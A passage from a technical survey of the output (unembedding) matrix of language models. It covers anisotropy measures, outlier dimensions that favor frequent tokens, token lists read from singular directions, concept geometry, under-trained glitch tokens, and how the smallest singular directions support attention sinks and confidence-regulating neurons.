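The derivation also doesn't apply directly to W, which has one row per token no matter how often the token occurs. Huang, Fang and colleagues justify near-perpendicularity by comparing token vectors with random ones, and a matrix of random rows of equal length has an almost flat spectrum. Their main measurements come from the feed-forward layers of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The derivation explains why common words dominate the stream of vectors entering a model, but an explanation of W's spectrum has to be based on the training updates, where a token's frequency determines how far and in which direction its row moves.

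### Measuring anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of a set of vectors to point the same way. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between different vectors x₁, …, xₙ:

A = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A value near 1 means the vectors form a narrow cone, and a value near 0 is supposed to mean they spread evenly. For large n, A is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector after rescaling every vector to length one, so it detects little besides a shift common to all the vectors.

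The toy matrix shows both faults of this measure. Its average cosine is −0.33, the lowest possible for four vectors, even though the matrix is uneven, with one singular value four times the other. Adding (0, 3) to every row raises the average cosine to 0.57 without changing any predictions.

A better measure uses the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of the vectors' covariance matrix, which ignores their mean. The participation ratio,

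PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

counts how many directions the vectors effectively use. It is d if all eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Rescaling it to (PR − 1)/(d − 1) gives a score from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to IsoScore, a measure from 2022 that, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk note, depends only on the covariance matrix. The toy matrix scores 0.12 both before and after the shift.

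It also matters which vectors someone measures, because a common shift has different consequences in each case:

- In the rows of W, it changes no probabilities.
- In the input embedding rows, it changes the vectors that enter the first layer.
- In the final hidden states, it adds the same vector of logits, W times the average hidden state, in every context. This favors some tokens over others everywhere.

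### From narrow cones to shifted clouds

The first reports concerned tied matrices. Gao and colleagues trained a transformer to translate English into German and found that nearly all pairs of token vectors had a positive cosine. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older word-embedding method, spread around the origin, as did the output weights of a small handwritten-digit classifier. The same year, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the hidden states of contextual models such as BERT and GPT-2 also occupy a narrow cone.

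Researchers treated the cone as a defect that limited what models could express. Gao and colleagues penalized the average cosine between token vectors in the training loss, which lowered perplexity by 2.0 on WikiText-2, a small benchmark. *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control* controlled the singular values directly, training the output matrix toward a slowly decaying spectrum.

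In 2021, Biś and colleagues showed that the token vectors form a cloud shifted away from the origin, and that subtracting the average vector makes them nearly isotropic. The picture of a cone was misleading because a distant cloud of any shape looks like a narrow cone from the origin.

Measurements on current models differ sharply between tied and untied matrices. Guha computed the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between input embedding rows in 45 open models. This value is 0.21 for the tied Qwen3-4B and 0.06 for the untied Qwen3-8B, and 0.29 for the tied Llama-3.2-3B and 0.06 for the untied Llama-3.1-8B. In Guha's data too, tied matrices resemble separate output matrices, whose cosines follow a visibly different pattern from those of separate input matrices.

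The low values for large models therefore describe their input rows and don't show that W is isotropic. Tying alone doesn't explain the high values either, since the tied Gemma-3-27B has a value of only 0.07.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

The titles of two 2024 papers give opposite answers. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot argued that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions. They found it in transformers trained on images and sound, and in language models that do not predict tokens from a vocabulary with a long tail of rare words, so rare tokens can't be the cause in those models.

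According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer replied with a counterexample, finding that large Pythia models are more isotropic than comparable models and attributing this to Pythia's separate input and output matrices.

A single well-trained isotropic transformer is enough to refute the claim that the architecture makes anisotropy unavoidable, but not the weaker claim that self-attention encourages it. The evidence that anisotropy isn't inherent is quite strong for the rows of W, since changing only the optimizer for the token rows removed nearly all of the common shift in small models. But this experiment provides no evidence about hidden states, which were the subject of the 2024 dispute. The question is harder to settle for hidden states, partly because a handful of coordinates can determine the average cosine.

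### How a few coordinates dominate similarity

Suppose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining coordinate always equals 64. Its square is 4,096, about equal to the sum of the other coordinates' squares, so any two hidden states have a cosine of about 0.5. The cosine would be about 0 without that coordinate and about 0.75 with three like it.

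Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in trained models such as BERT and GPT-2. Often one to three coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. A constant coordinate cancels out of a distance, so the rogue dimensions must also vary substantially. The coordinates that dominated the similarity measures were not usually the ones that mattered most for the models' behavior. Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, largely corrects the problem.

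Other studies found that removing extreme coordinates does damage models. The studies disagree partly about which coordinates matter and in which layer. The clearest results for W come from the vector it multiplies directly.

### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model predict the next token after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value over all passages ranked among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer. Then they set all of a model's outlier dimensions to zero.

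| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers removed | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
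| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers made predictions less accurate and more varied, with fewer frequent words and more rare ones. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. With only the outliers kept, Pythia-12B predicted "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" in another 5,015, and it was right 4.7% of the time. With 36 random coordinates kept instead, it was right less than 0.1% of the time.

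Multiplying each coordinate by its column in W gives its contribution to every token's logit. When Pythia-12B predicts a very common token such as "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contribute about 5 to that token's logit, about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates together. When the correct next token is "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the" and only a little to that of "States", so the other coordinates have to outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant that favors frequent words in every context.

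A constant coordinate adds the same vector to the logits every time, as a separate bias for each token would. In models that lack such a bias, the outlier dimensions appear to supply one. In Pythia-12B, part of this bias comes from the learned constants in the final normalization. Of the 39 coordinates where those constants are unusually large, 20 are outlier dimensions. Llama has no learned constants there, and its outliers seem to come from the last feed-forward layer alone.

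Pythia-12B favored frequent words before most of its outlier dimensions appeared. After 500 training steps, it already overpredicted words like "the" and "and", but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing that dimension changed almost nothing. Many more appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, after which removing them began to have an effect. The model seems to learn the preference by other means and later move it into a few coordinates.

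Outlier dimensions don't favor frequent words in every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions to the logits nearly cancel, so these coordinates can be extreme without affecting predictions much. Removing StableLM's outliers made its output less varied, for unknown reasons. An earlier study by Puccetti and colleagues also found the reverse effect in BERT, which predicted frequent words more often after its extreme dimensions were removed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that BERT's different architecture and a different definition of outliers may explain this.

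Massive activations also involve extreme values, but they are distinct from outlier dimensions. They occur only at particular positions or for particular input tokens, such as punctuation marks, and can reach about 1,000 times the average value. A model typically has four or fewer, mostly in its middle layers. They influence the output indirectly through attention sinks, which are positions that absorb attention when an attention head has nothing useful to add. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layers of the eight models they studied. Someone searching those layers for an output direction to edit will therefore find outlier dimensions but is unlikely to find massive activations.

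### When a coordinate is a singular direction

An outlier dimension is a single coordinate, whereas a leading singular direction of W usually mixes many coordinates. Coordinate j is a singular direction exactly when column j of W is perpendicular to all the other columns, and its singular value is then the length of that column. Both coordinates of the toy model meet this condition, so the example is easy to read but unrepresentative.

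Rotating the space can remove an outlier dimension while keeping the common shift that it represented. Multiplying every final hidden state by a rotation matrix and rotating W to match leaves the logits and singular values unchanged, but it can turn a constant of 64 in one coordinate into a constant of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates.

Real models are not symmetric under rotation, because the normalization weights γ and Adam's rescaling act on each coordinate separately. Individual coordinates can therefore come to differ from the rest during training. Folding γ into W makes some of these coordinates more prominent in the spectrum. In Pythia-12B, 16 of the 52 coordinates with unusually large γ are outlier dimensions, and folding lengthens their columns.

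Macocco and colleagues compared outlier dimensions with the singular vectors of the last feed-forward layer's output weights, not with those of W. Of the 43 largest entries in the second singular vector of those output weights, 25 were in outlier dimensions. This shows where the large values come from, but not whether W has singular directions concentrated in the same dimensions. A direct test would sum the squares of a singular direction's entries in the outlier dimensions. For the 36 outliers of Pythia-12B, the sum would be 1 if the direction lay entirely within those dimensions and about 0.007 if the direction were random.

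### What these directions can control

Scaling the outlier dimensions can change how common a model's words are. Halving them in Pythia-12B would lower the logit of "the" by about 2.5, making it about 12 times less likely relative to a token that the outliers do not affect. Greedy decoding would still choose a word that the context strongly favors, but when several words are plausible, rarer ones would be chosen more often.

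This control is crude. Removing the outliers entirely lowered accuracy by 4.7 to 17.7 percentage points in the five typical models, because frequent words are often the right answer. The effect also varies by model, and in StableLM the same edit reduced variety. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes individual neurons that adjust the influence of token frequency in smaller models. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether these neurons and the outlier dimensions belong to the same mechanism.

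Evidence that such dimensions carry more specific behaviors comes mainly from models trained for one task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff reported in 2023 that, after fine-tuning, a single outlier dimension could be enough to perform a classification task with few errors. Fine-tuning had trained the model to make one distinction, which a coordinate with a large range could easily encode. Neither this result nor the work of Macocco and colleagues, who tested only next-token prediction on Wikipedia text, shows that a general-purpose model encodes refusal or toxicity in its outlier dimensions.

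Rogue dimensions are also likely to offer little control over behavior. To the extent that a coordinate is constant, rescaling it changes the odds between any two tokens by the same factor in every context. Rescaling could lower the odds of an apology's first word relative to another token, but by the same factor after a harmless request as after a dangerous one. Distinguishing the two requests requires a direction along which their hidden states differ.

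## Reading the largest singular directions

Token frequency doesn't account for every large singular direction of W. Many of these directions group tokens that people recognize as related, such as Korean characters or programming terms. Anyone who has the weights and the tokenizer can list these groups without running the model. The lists reveal much more about how training arranged the vocabulary than about what the model tends to write.

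### Listing tokens without running the model

Each singular direction vᵢ has a pattern aᵢ with one entry per token. Listing the tokens with the largest entries gives a readable description of the direction. If the final hidden state pointed exactly along vᵢ, the logits would be proportional to aᵢ, and the listed tokens would be the most probable ones. Real hidden states combine many directions, so a token can be at the top of a list and still rarely be the most probable token.

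In 2022, interpretability researchers used this method on the attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2 medium. They decomposed each weight matrix and multiplied its singular directions by the unembedding matrix to get token lists. In the later layers, roughly 70–80% of the top 50 directions had a recognizable theme, while random matrices produced no themes. The two ends of a direction sometimes had opposite themes, such as fire and ice. The first direction usually had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other.

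Miyashita applied the idea to W itself in three models, using five lines of code. For each of the 30 largest directions, he listed the 20 tokens with the highest entries and computed a coherence score, the average cosine similarity between those tokens' rows.

| Model | First singular value | Second singular value | Ratio | Average coherence | Highest coherence | Tokens on the most coherent direction |
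|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Punctuation and words like "the" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | 0.39 | 0.88 | English words in pre-1800 spelling |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Korean characters |

The highest scores are approximate, because the paper is inconsistent about them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the main text gives 0.30 and the appendix 0.41.

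GPT-OSS-120B also has directions for capitalized specification terms (INTERNAL, VALID, REQUIRED), plural programming nouns (Arguments, Dependencies, Errors) and Spanish field names (.usuario, .estado). Gemma-2-2B has directions for French plural adjectives and for adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably". Most of Qwen2.5-1.5B's directions mix unrelated languages and subjects.

Some of these themes are less clear in the full lists. Miyashita describes GPT-OSS-120B's third direction as attribute and category nouns, citing "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries", and connects it to the logical relations "is a" and "has a". The same list includes "Spill", "Frequ" and "Perman". All of these tokens are capitalized words or fragments that follow a space, so this spelling pattern fits the list better than the logical relations do.

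Part of the coherence score also comes from the selection method, which picks tokens with high entries in aᵢ, and the rows of such tokens tend to point along vᵢ. If each row has a cosine of c with vᵢ and the rows are otherwise unrelated, their average cosine with one another is c², so a c of only 0.55 gives a score of 0.30. Miyashita did not centre W, so any shift common to all rows raises the score further. A fair test would centre the rows and compare each score with that of random tokens.

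### What the first direction may be listing

Miyashita interprets the differences between the three spectra as different design philosophies. On this view, Gemma's few dominant directions make its choice of words easier to control, while GPT-OSS-120B spreads its vocabulary over many specialized directions. He did not test this by changing any weights. The comparison is also confounded because Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B use one matrix for both input and output, while GPT-OSS-120B uses separate ones. A large ratio between the first two singular values of an uncentred matrix may also mainly reflect the average row, which doesn't affect the probabilities in most models.

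The most surprising result is that the words listed for Gemma's first direction include old English spellings such as "myſelf" and "Houſe", with the long s that English printers abandoned around 1800. Miyashita concludes that digitized historical documents made up a substantial part of the training data and had a dominant influence on W.

These are more likely just rare tokens. Nicola Cancedda found that the first singular direction of LLaMA-2's unembedding matrix tracks token frequency, as the first directions of GPT-2's other weights usually do. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, a program that prints only one end of a direction may show frequent tokens for one model and rare tokens for another. GPT-OSS-120B's first list contains the comma, "the", "and" and "to", which are among the most frequent tokens in English. Gemma's list would then come from the opposite end. Its coherence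 of 0.88 means the rows are almost parallel, as expected for rare tokens that training has pushed in nearly the same way.

This explanation is an inference from other models. Someone could test it by listing the tokens at both ends of the direction and correlating the entries of a₁ with token counts in a large text collection.

Many rare tokens that drifted together can produce a large singular value, so a large value is not evidence that the listed tokens were common in training. However, the old spellings could only have entered the vocabulary if the data used to build the tokenizer included some historical text.

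### Directions that can rotate

If two singular values are equal, their singular directions are not unique. Suppose σ₁ = σ₂ = σ. The two terms of the decomposition then satisfy

σ(a₁v₁ᵀ + a₂v₂ᵀ) = σ(a₊v₊ᵀ + a₋v₋ᵀ)

where a₊ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2, a₋ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2, and v₊ and v₋ are defined in the same way. Any other rotation of the pair works as well. Only the plane that the two directions span is fixed.

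The toy model shows how much this can change a token list. Multiplying the second column of its matrix by four makes both singular values equal to 4, which makes the following two decompositions equally valid. One has the original patterns, (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), and its first list contains cup and glass. The other has the patterns (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2, and its first direction contrasts cup with quark and gives zero weight to glass and zebra.

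Trained matrices rarely have exactly equal singular values, but nearly equal ones cause a similar problem. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a small change to the weights can rotate a singular direction by an angle of at most roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the nearest other singular value. In GPT-OSS-120B, the direction with the Spanish field names has a singular value of 5.42, and the next one, with plurals such as "centres" and "knots", has 5.40. The program returns a definite answer for this matrix, but slightly more training could blend the two lists.

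This affects Miyashita's comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow requests. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists did not change and no coherence score moved by more than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lists for several directions changed from brackets and punctuation to Turkish, Korean and English words after tuning. Miyashita concludes that tuning reassigned those directions to conversational vocabulary.

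The change may be much smaller than the lists suggest. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values fall only from 22.88 to 14.31, an average gap of about 0.5, so modest weight changes could mix neighboring directions. Reversing a direction's sign would also replace its whole list without changing the model. The near-identical lists for Gemma are more convincing, because rotations and sign changes are unlikely to make different matrices look the same.

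Comparing subspaces avoids both problems. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use the measure

g(k) = (1/k) ‖AₖᵀBₖ‖²

where the columns of Aₖ and Bₖ are the first k eigenvectors of the two matrices being compared, and the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries of the product. The measure is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, whatever their signs or rotation inside it. Computing it from the patterns of the base and tuned matrices would show how much Qwen's leading directions really changed.

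### Offensive tokens in a list

In several of Qwen2.5-1.5B's top 30 directions, Miyashita found words he considered too offensive to print. They were scattered among unrelated words, in lists with coherence below 0.20, and appeared in both the base and the tuned model. He argues that tuning does not remove such content and that developers should decompose W as a standard check before releasing a model.

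Those lists show that the vocabulary contains offensive tokens with high entries on some large directions, but not that the model tends to produce them. That tendency depends on how often the earlier layers compute a hidden state that favors these tokens, and tuning can change those layers without changing W. A model also needs vectors for offensive words to recognize them in a user's message.

A clean list also doesn't show that the whole vocabulary is clean. Thirty lists of 20 tokens contain at most 600 of Qwen's 151,936 tokens, taken from one end of 2% of its directions. Miyashita reports no such vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B or Gemma-2-2B, but searching every token in their vocabularies would be a more reliable check. The lists could still help a reviewer decide where to look first, a more modest use that he also proposes.

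### Whitening the rows

One alternative to reading individual directions is to change how similarity between rows is measured. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product, which weights directions by the inverse of the rows' covariance matrix Σ:

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀΣ⁻¹y

Their aim was a geometry in which moving along the direction for one concept leaves unrelated concepts unchanged. Nava and Wyart use an equivalent transformation, called whitening, which subtracts the average row μ and rescales:

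w̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(w − μ)

Ordinary dot products between whitened rows equal causal inner products between centred rows. Multiplying W by an invertible matrix and the hidden states by its inverse doesn't change these products, so folding the normalization weights γ into W doesn't affect them.

In the toy model, whitening turns cup's row from (2, 0.5) into (1, 1) and glass's row from (2, −0.5) into (1, −1). Their cosine similarity falls from 0.88 to 0 because the strong direction no longer outweighs the weak one. In a real model, whitening also amplifies any noise in the weak directions.

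Whitening can't improve the token lists, however. A fully whitened matrix has equal singular values, so its singular directions have no ranking and any rotation of them is equally valid. Whitening is still useful for comparing words or concepts that a researcher has already chosen.

### Concept hierarchies from word statistics

Park and colleagues used such comparisons to find hierarchies in W. They found that the direction for a specific concept, such as "bird", is approximately the direction for the broader concept "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it. Their explanation is that a model should be able to switch from describing a bird to describing a fish without changing whether it is describing an animal.

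Nava and Wyart show that word statistics alone can produce this geometry. They start with a measure of how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. On average, M falls approximately exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Word2Vec's vectors approximately follow the leading eigenvectors of M, so this decay predicts their geometry.

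A reduced version of the argument needs only four words. Flower and tree are both plants, and bird and fish are both animals. Let f₀ be the value of M for a word with itself, f₂ for two words of the same kind, which are two steps apart, and f₄ for words of different kinds, which are four steps apart. The matrix M then has these eigenvectors:

| Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue | Value with the fitted decay |
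|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | f₀ + f₂ + 2f₄ | 2.16 |
| + | + | − | − | f₀ + f₂ − 2f₄ | 2.11 |
| + | − | 0 | 0 | f₀ − f₂ | 1.80 |
| 0 | 0 | + | − | f₀ − f₂ | 1.80 |

The second eigenvector separates plants from animals, and the last two make finer distinctions. This order holds whenever f₂ > f₄ > 0. The last two eigenvalues are equal, so a program could also return a direction with flower and bird at one end and tree and fish at the other, and a reader might try to explain a concept that doesn't exist.

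Nava and Wyart proved the general result for binary trees and tested it on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The leading directions of Gemma 2B's unembedding rows matched the predicted directions much better than they did after shuffling the words, with or without whitening. Vectors computed from the fitted decay alone also had the nearly perpendicular refinements that Park and colleagues had observed.

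Recognizable groups in W are weak evidence that a model uses the corresponding concepts in its reasoning, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar rows whether or not the model reasons with those concepts. But the proof applies to Word2Vec rather than to transformer training, and the tests covered one language model and only words with a single relevant meaning. They also do not rule out that a model uses this geometry once it exists.

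### Sparse dictionaries

The singular value decomposition can return at most d directions, all perpendicular, while a vocabulary may have many more themes than that. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fit a larger set of directions, called features, and describe each row with only a few of them:

wₜ = μ + Σᵢ zₜᵢdᵢ + rₜ

Here dᵢ is a feature's direction, zₜᵢ is its weight for token t, and rₜ is the part of the row left unexplained. For Qwen3.5-2B, the dictionary has 65,536 features, and each row can use up to 256. Multiplying the equation by a hidden state splits a token's logit into contributions from the features and from rₜ.

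To test the method, they reconstructed 8,009 logit differences in six models of up to 9 billion parameters. The median error was 10.1% of the true difference, compared with 75.4% when they used the 256 largest principal components of the rows (the largest singular directions of the centred matrix). Even the 256 largest directions can therefore miss most of the logit difference between two particular tokens. Part of the dictionary's advantage comes from its size, but a dictionary of cluster centers with the same number of directions still had an error of 36.4%.

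Features can also distinguish the meanings of one word. "Bug" has a single row in W, whether it refers to an insect or a software fault, but insect features contribute more to its logit in one context and software features in the other. On a benchmark of 20 ambiguous words, the contributions of eight features per meaning identified the right meaning 89.9% of the time in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 95.8% for a simple classifier that used the whole hidden state.

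In their study of Pythia's training, He and colleagues tested whether a few features determine a specific choice. They used half of a set of sentences to find the eight features that contributed most to choosing the right verb form, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They then removed these features from a reconstructed W and tested it on the other half, using hidden states from early in training. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 48.7%, roughly chance level. Accuracy was 93.8% with only those eight features and 93.1% when comparable random features were removed instead.

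Fitting a dictionary takes 6 to 12 hours on a graphics processor, compared with minutes for a singular value decomposition, and the result depends on the random seed and the chosen size. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same logit but divide it differently among their features. A good fit to the rows also doesn't guarantee good predictions. The dictionary for Gemma-4-E2B captured most of the variation in the rows, but the reconstructed matrix gave the same most likely token as the original in only 33% of cases.

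### When singular vectors match features

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives conditions that justify interpreting singular vectors. The paper studies attention heads, which determine how strongly one position in a text draws on another. A head scores a pair of hidden states r and s as rᵀΩs, where Ω is a learned matrix. The paper treats each hidden state as a sum of features, which are directions that represent concepts.

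Suppose a head should give a high score exactly when feature x is present in r and feature y is present in s. They prove that training produces a matrix Ω with one nonzero singular value and the singular vectors

u ∝ Σₓ⁻¹x and v ∝ Σᵧ⁻¹y

where Σₓ and Σᵧ describe how the features that can occur in r and in s are spread over the space. If the features are spread evenly, the singular vectors match x and y exactly. Otherwise they are distorted, and correcting the distortion requires information about the features as well as the weights. In simulations with unevenness close to the highest level estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

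Real features can't be observed directly, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors typically accounted for a head's attention to a token in a name-identification task. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this concentration. The largest contributions often came from the vectors with the smallest singular values, so a list of the top directions would have missed them.

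The theorem does not apply to W. A head in this theory responds to fewer features than it has dimensions, whereas W produces scores for tens of thousands of tokens with a few thousand directions. No comparable result shows that W's singular directions should match the concepts a model uses.

### Finding under-trained tokens

The clearest practical success of reading W comes from individual rows rather than singular directions. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model and sometimes use different text for each, so some tokens enter the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in training. These under-trained tokens can become glitch tokens, which cause strange output when they appear in a prompt. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". The fragment "GoldMagikarp" appeared in the 2022 token lists for GPT-2, apparently in a list of the least frequent tokens, a little over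 two months before researchers first documented the problem systematically.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, detect under-trained tokens automatically. Vocabularies often contain entries known to be unused, such as reserved slots, and the rows for these entries end up pointing in a similar direction. A token whose row has a small cosine distance to them is probably under-trained too. A second indicator is the length of the token's input vector. Land and Bartolo then confirm the candidates by asking the model to repeat them. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the indicators correlate with how often each token occurred in that data.

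Miyashita proposes a score based on the singular value decomposition:

S(t) = Σₖ σₖ|aₖ(t)| = Σₖ|wₜ·vₖ|

The second form shows that the score is the sum of the absolute values of the token's row coordinates along the singular directions. This sum is always between the row's length and √d times that length, so the score probably flags mostly short rows, and finding those doesn't require a decomposition.

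Any token scoring more than two standard deviations below the average counts as a candidate. This cutoff flagged 9,819 tokens in GPT-OSS-120B (4.88% of the vocabulary), 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (3.87%) and 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B (2.17%). It would flag about 2.3% of any normally distributed set of scores, so Gemma's total is not evidence of a problem. Gemma's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single characters and control codes. The lowest-scoring tokens in GPT-OSS-120B included empty reserved slots, Chinese lottery spam and a Chinese token about a plant encyclopedia that users had already reported as a glitch token. Miyashita did not test the score on labeled examples, so its error rate is unknown.

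Testing a model's behavior gives much higher counts. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. By this definition, 17.17% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% of those in Qwen3.8-27B are glitch tokens. These figures are not comparable with counts based on weights, because a model can miscount the letters of a word it has seen millions of times.

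Tang and colleagues also repaired many of these tokens without changing any weights, by replacing each one with other tokens that spell the same text. For example, when a model received "fortawesome" as one token, it described a fort-building game, but after the replacement, it correctly described an icon library. The method fixed an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens across ten models and caused no new failures among normal tokens. Since it changes only the model's input, the token's input vector is probably a main cause of such failures. In models with separate input and output matrices, W can therefore help identify an under-trained token, but editing the token's row in W would not correct how the model processes it as input.

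## What the smallest singular directions do

In the ten models that Xu examined, the squared singular values of the bottom 5% of W's singular directions average 31–41% of the mean over all directions. The only values near zero were two in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B. Some papers call the smallest directions a null space, meaning a set of directions that W maps to zero, but this is inaccurate for most models. Researchers often treat these directions as negligible, and low-rank compression discards them first.

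Models also use these directions heavily. Just before the last layer, the hidden states in Xu's models have 1.5 to 6.6 times as much variance along the bottom 5% of directions as they would if the variance were spread evenly. Experiments have linked this activity to attention in the middle layers, the model's confidence, and the choice between the most likely tokens.

### Filtering the spectrum

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studies LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It divides the singular directions of W into 20 equal bands, ordered from largest to smallest singular value, and calls the last band "dark" because, like dark matter, it has little visible effect. Cancedda initially suspected that models use this band to store long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

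A spectral filter keeps the part of a vector that lies in chosen bands and deletes the rest. Cancedda applied filters at one place at a time, either the output of one feed-forward layer or the whole hidden state after a layer, then ran the rest of the model as usual on 405 English prompts and measured the average loss per token. For comparison, Cancedda also deleted the same number of random directions.

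Some components of these models write mostly into the dark band. Cancedda's filtering experiments ruled out the possibility that these are useless components that learned to write where they do no harm. When he filtered the output of feed-forward layer 3 (counting from 0) in the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the last 5% of singular directions.

### Attention sinks and the swap experiment

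An attention head copies information from the current and earlier positions, using weights that must add up to one. A head with nothing useful to copy therefore needs a position to absorb its weight, called an attention sink. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described how models use the first position as a sink. In LLaMA-2, this position holds a special marker that begins every text. A sink works best if the information copied from it barely affects the next-token prediction.

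In the 13-billion-parameter model, feed-forward layer 3 adds a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely in the dark band. The vector stays there until the last few layers replace it with a prediction for the start of the text. The 7-billion-parameter model creates its sink in layer 1, and the 70-billion-parameter model does so in two steps, in layers 2 and 8.

Deleting the dark band affects every position at once, so a rise in loss doesn't show which position matters. Cancedda instead swapped the filtered parts between different texts, keeping the layer and position the same. Because every text starts with the same marker and a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, the swap left the first position unchanged but gave all later positions content from the wrong text.

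The loss dropped sharply under deletion once the filter left the last 5% intact, but not under swapping. The drop returned when Cancedda deleted the bands at the first position only. The dark band therefore seems to serve mainly to maintain the sink in these models, rather than to carry information about the text.

Cancedda then tested filters that always keep the dark band. One keeps that band and the 14 bands with the largest singular values, and deletes the five in between, a quarter of all directions. Applying it after layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 24%. Experiments on code and on the other two model sizes supported the same conclusion.

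When a filter after layer 3 removed directions that were weak in both the input embedding and W, the model responded to a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska with a string of letters and numbers. With a filter that kept the sink but removed 10% of the directions, it wrote a coherent passage about the size of grizzly bears. Removing random directions at that layer also caused repetition, so the early layers are fragile in general. Cancedda suggests that without a sink, heads copy too much from earlier tokens.

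A few other tokens also attract attention from many later positions. From about layer 13, their hidden states have an unusually large component in the dark band, but these states are nearly perpendicular to the state at the first position. Cancedda could not determine whether these tokens serve as extra sinks.

These experiments cover only LLaMA-2 models without instruction tuning, and other models may produce sinks differently. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without normalization by replacing each varying divisor with a constant. In GPT-2 Medium, the hidden state at the first position then had a length of about 300 to 500, compared with up to about 3,600 in the original. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This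 means a sink doesn't require an exceptionally long vector, at least in GPT-2.

### How entropy neurons lower confidence

A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. Some neurons in the last layer have long output vectors that hardly change the logits when multiplied by W. Training usually penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably have some use. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over tokens.

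*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* explains how these neurons work. Each neuron's output vector lies mostly along the smallest singular directions of the unembedding matrix W. Adding this vector makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalization divides the state by a larger number. This shrinks every other component, including those that determine the logits. The logits move closer together and the prediction becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens stays almost the same.

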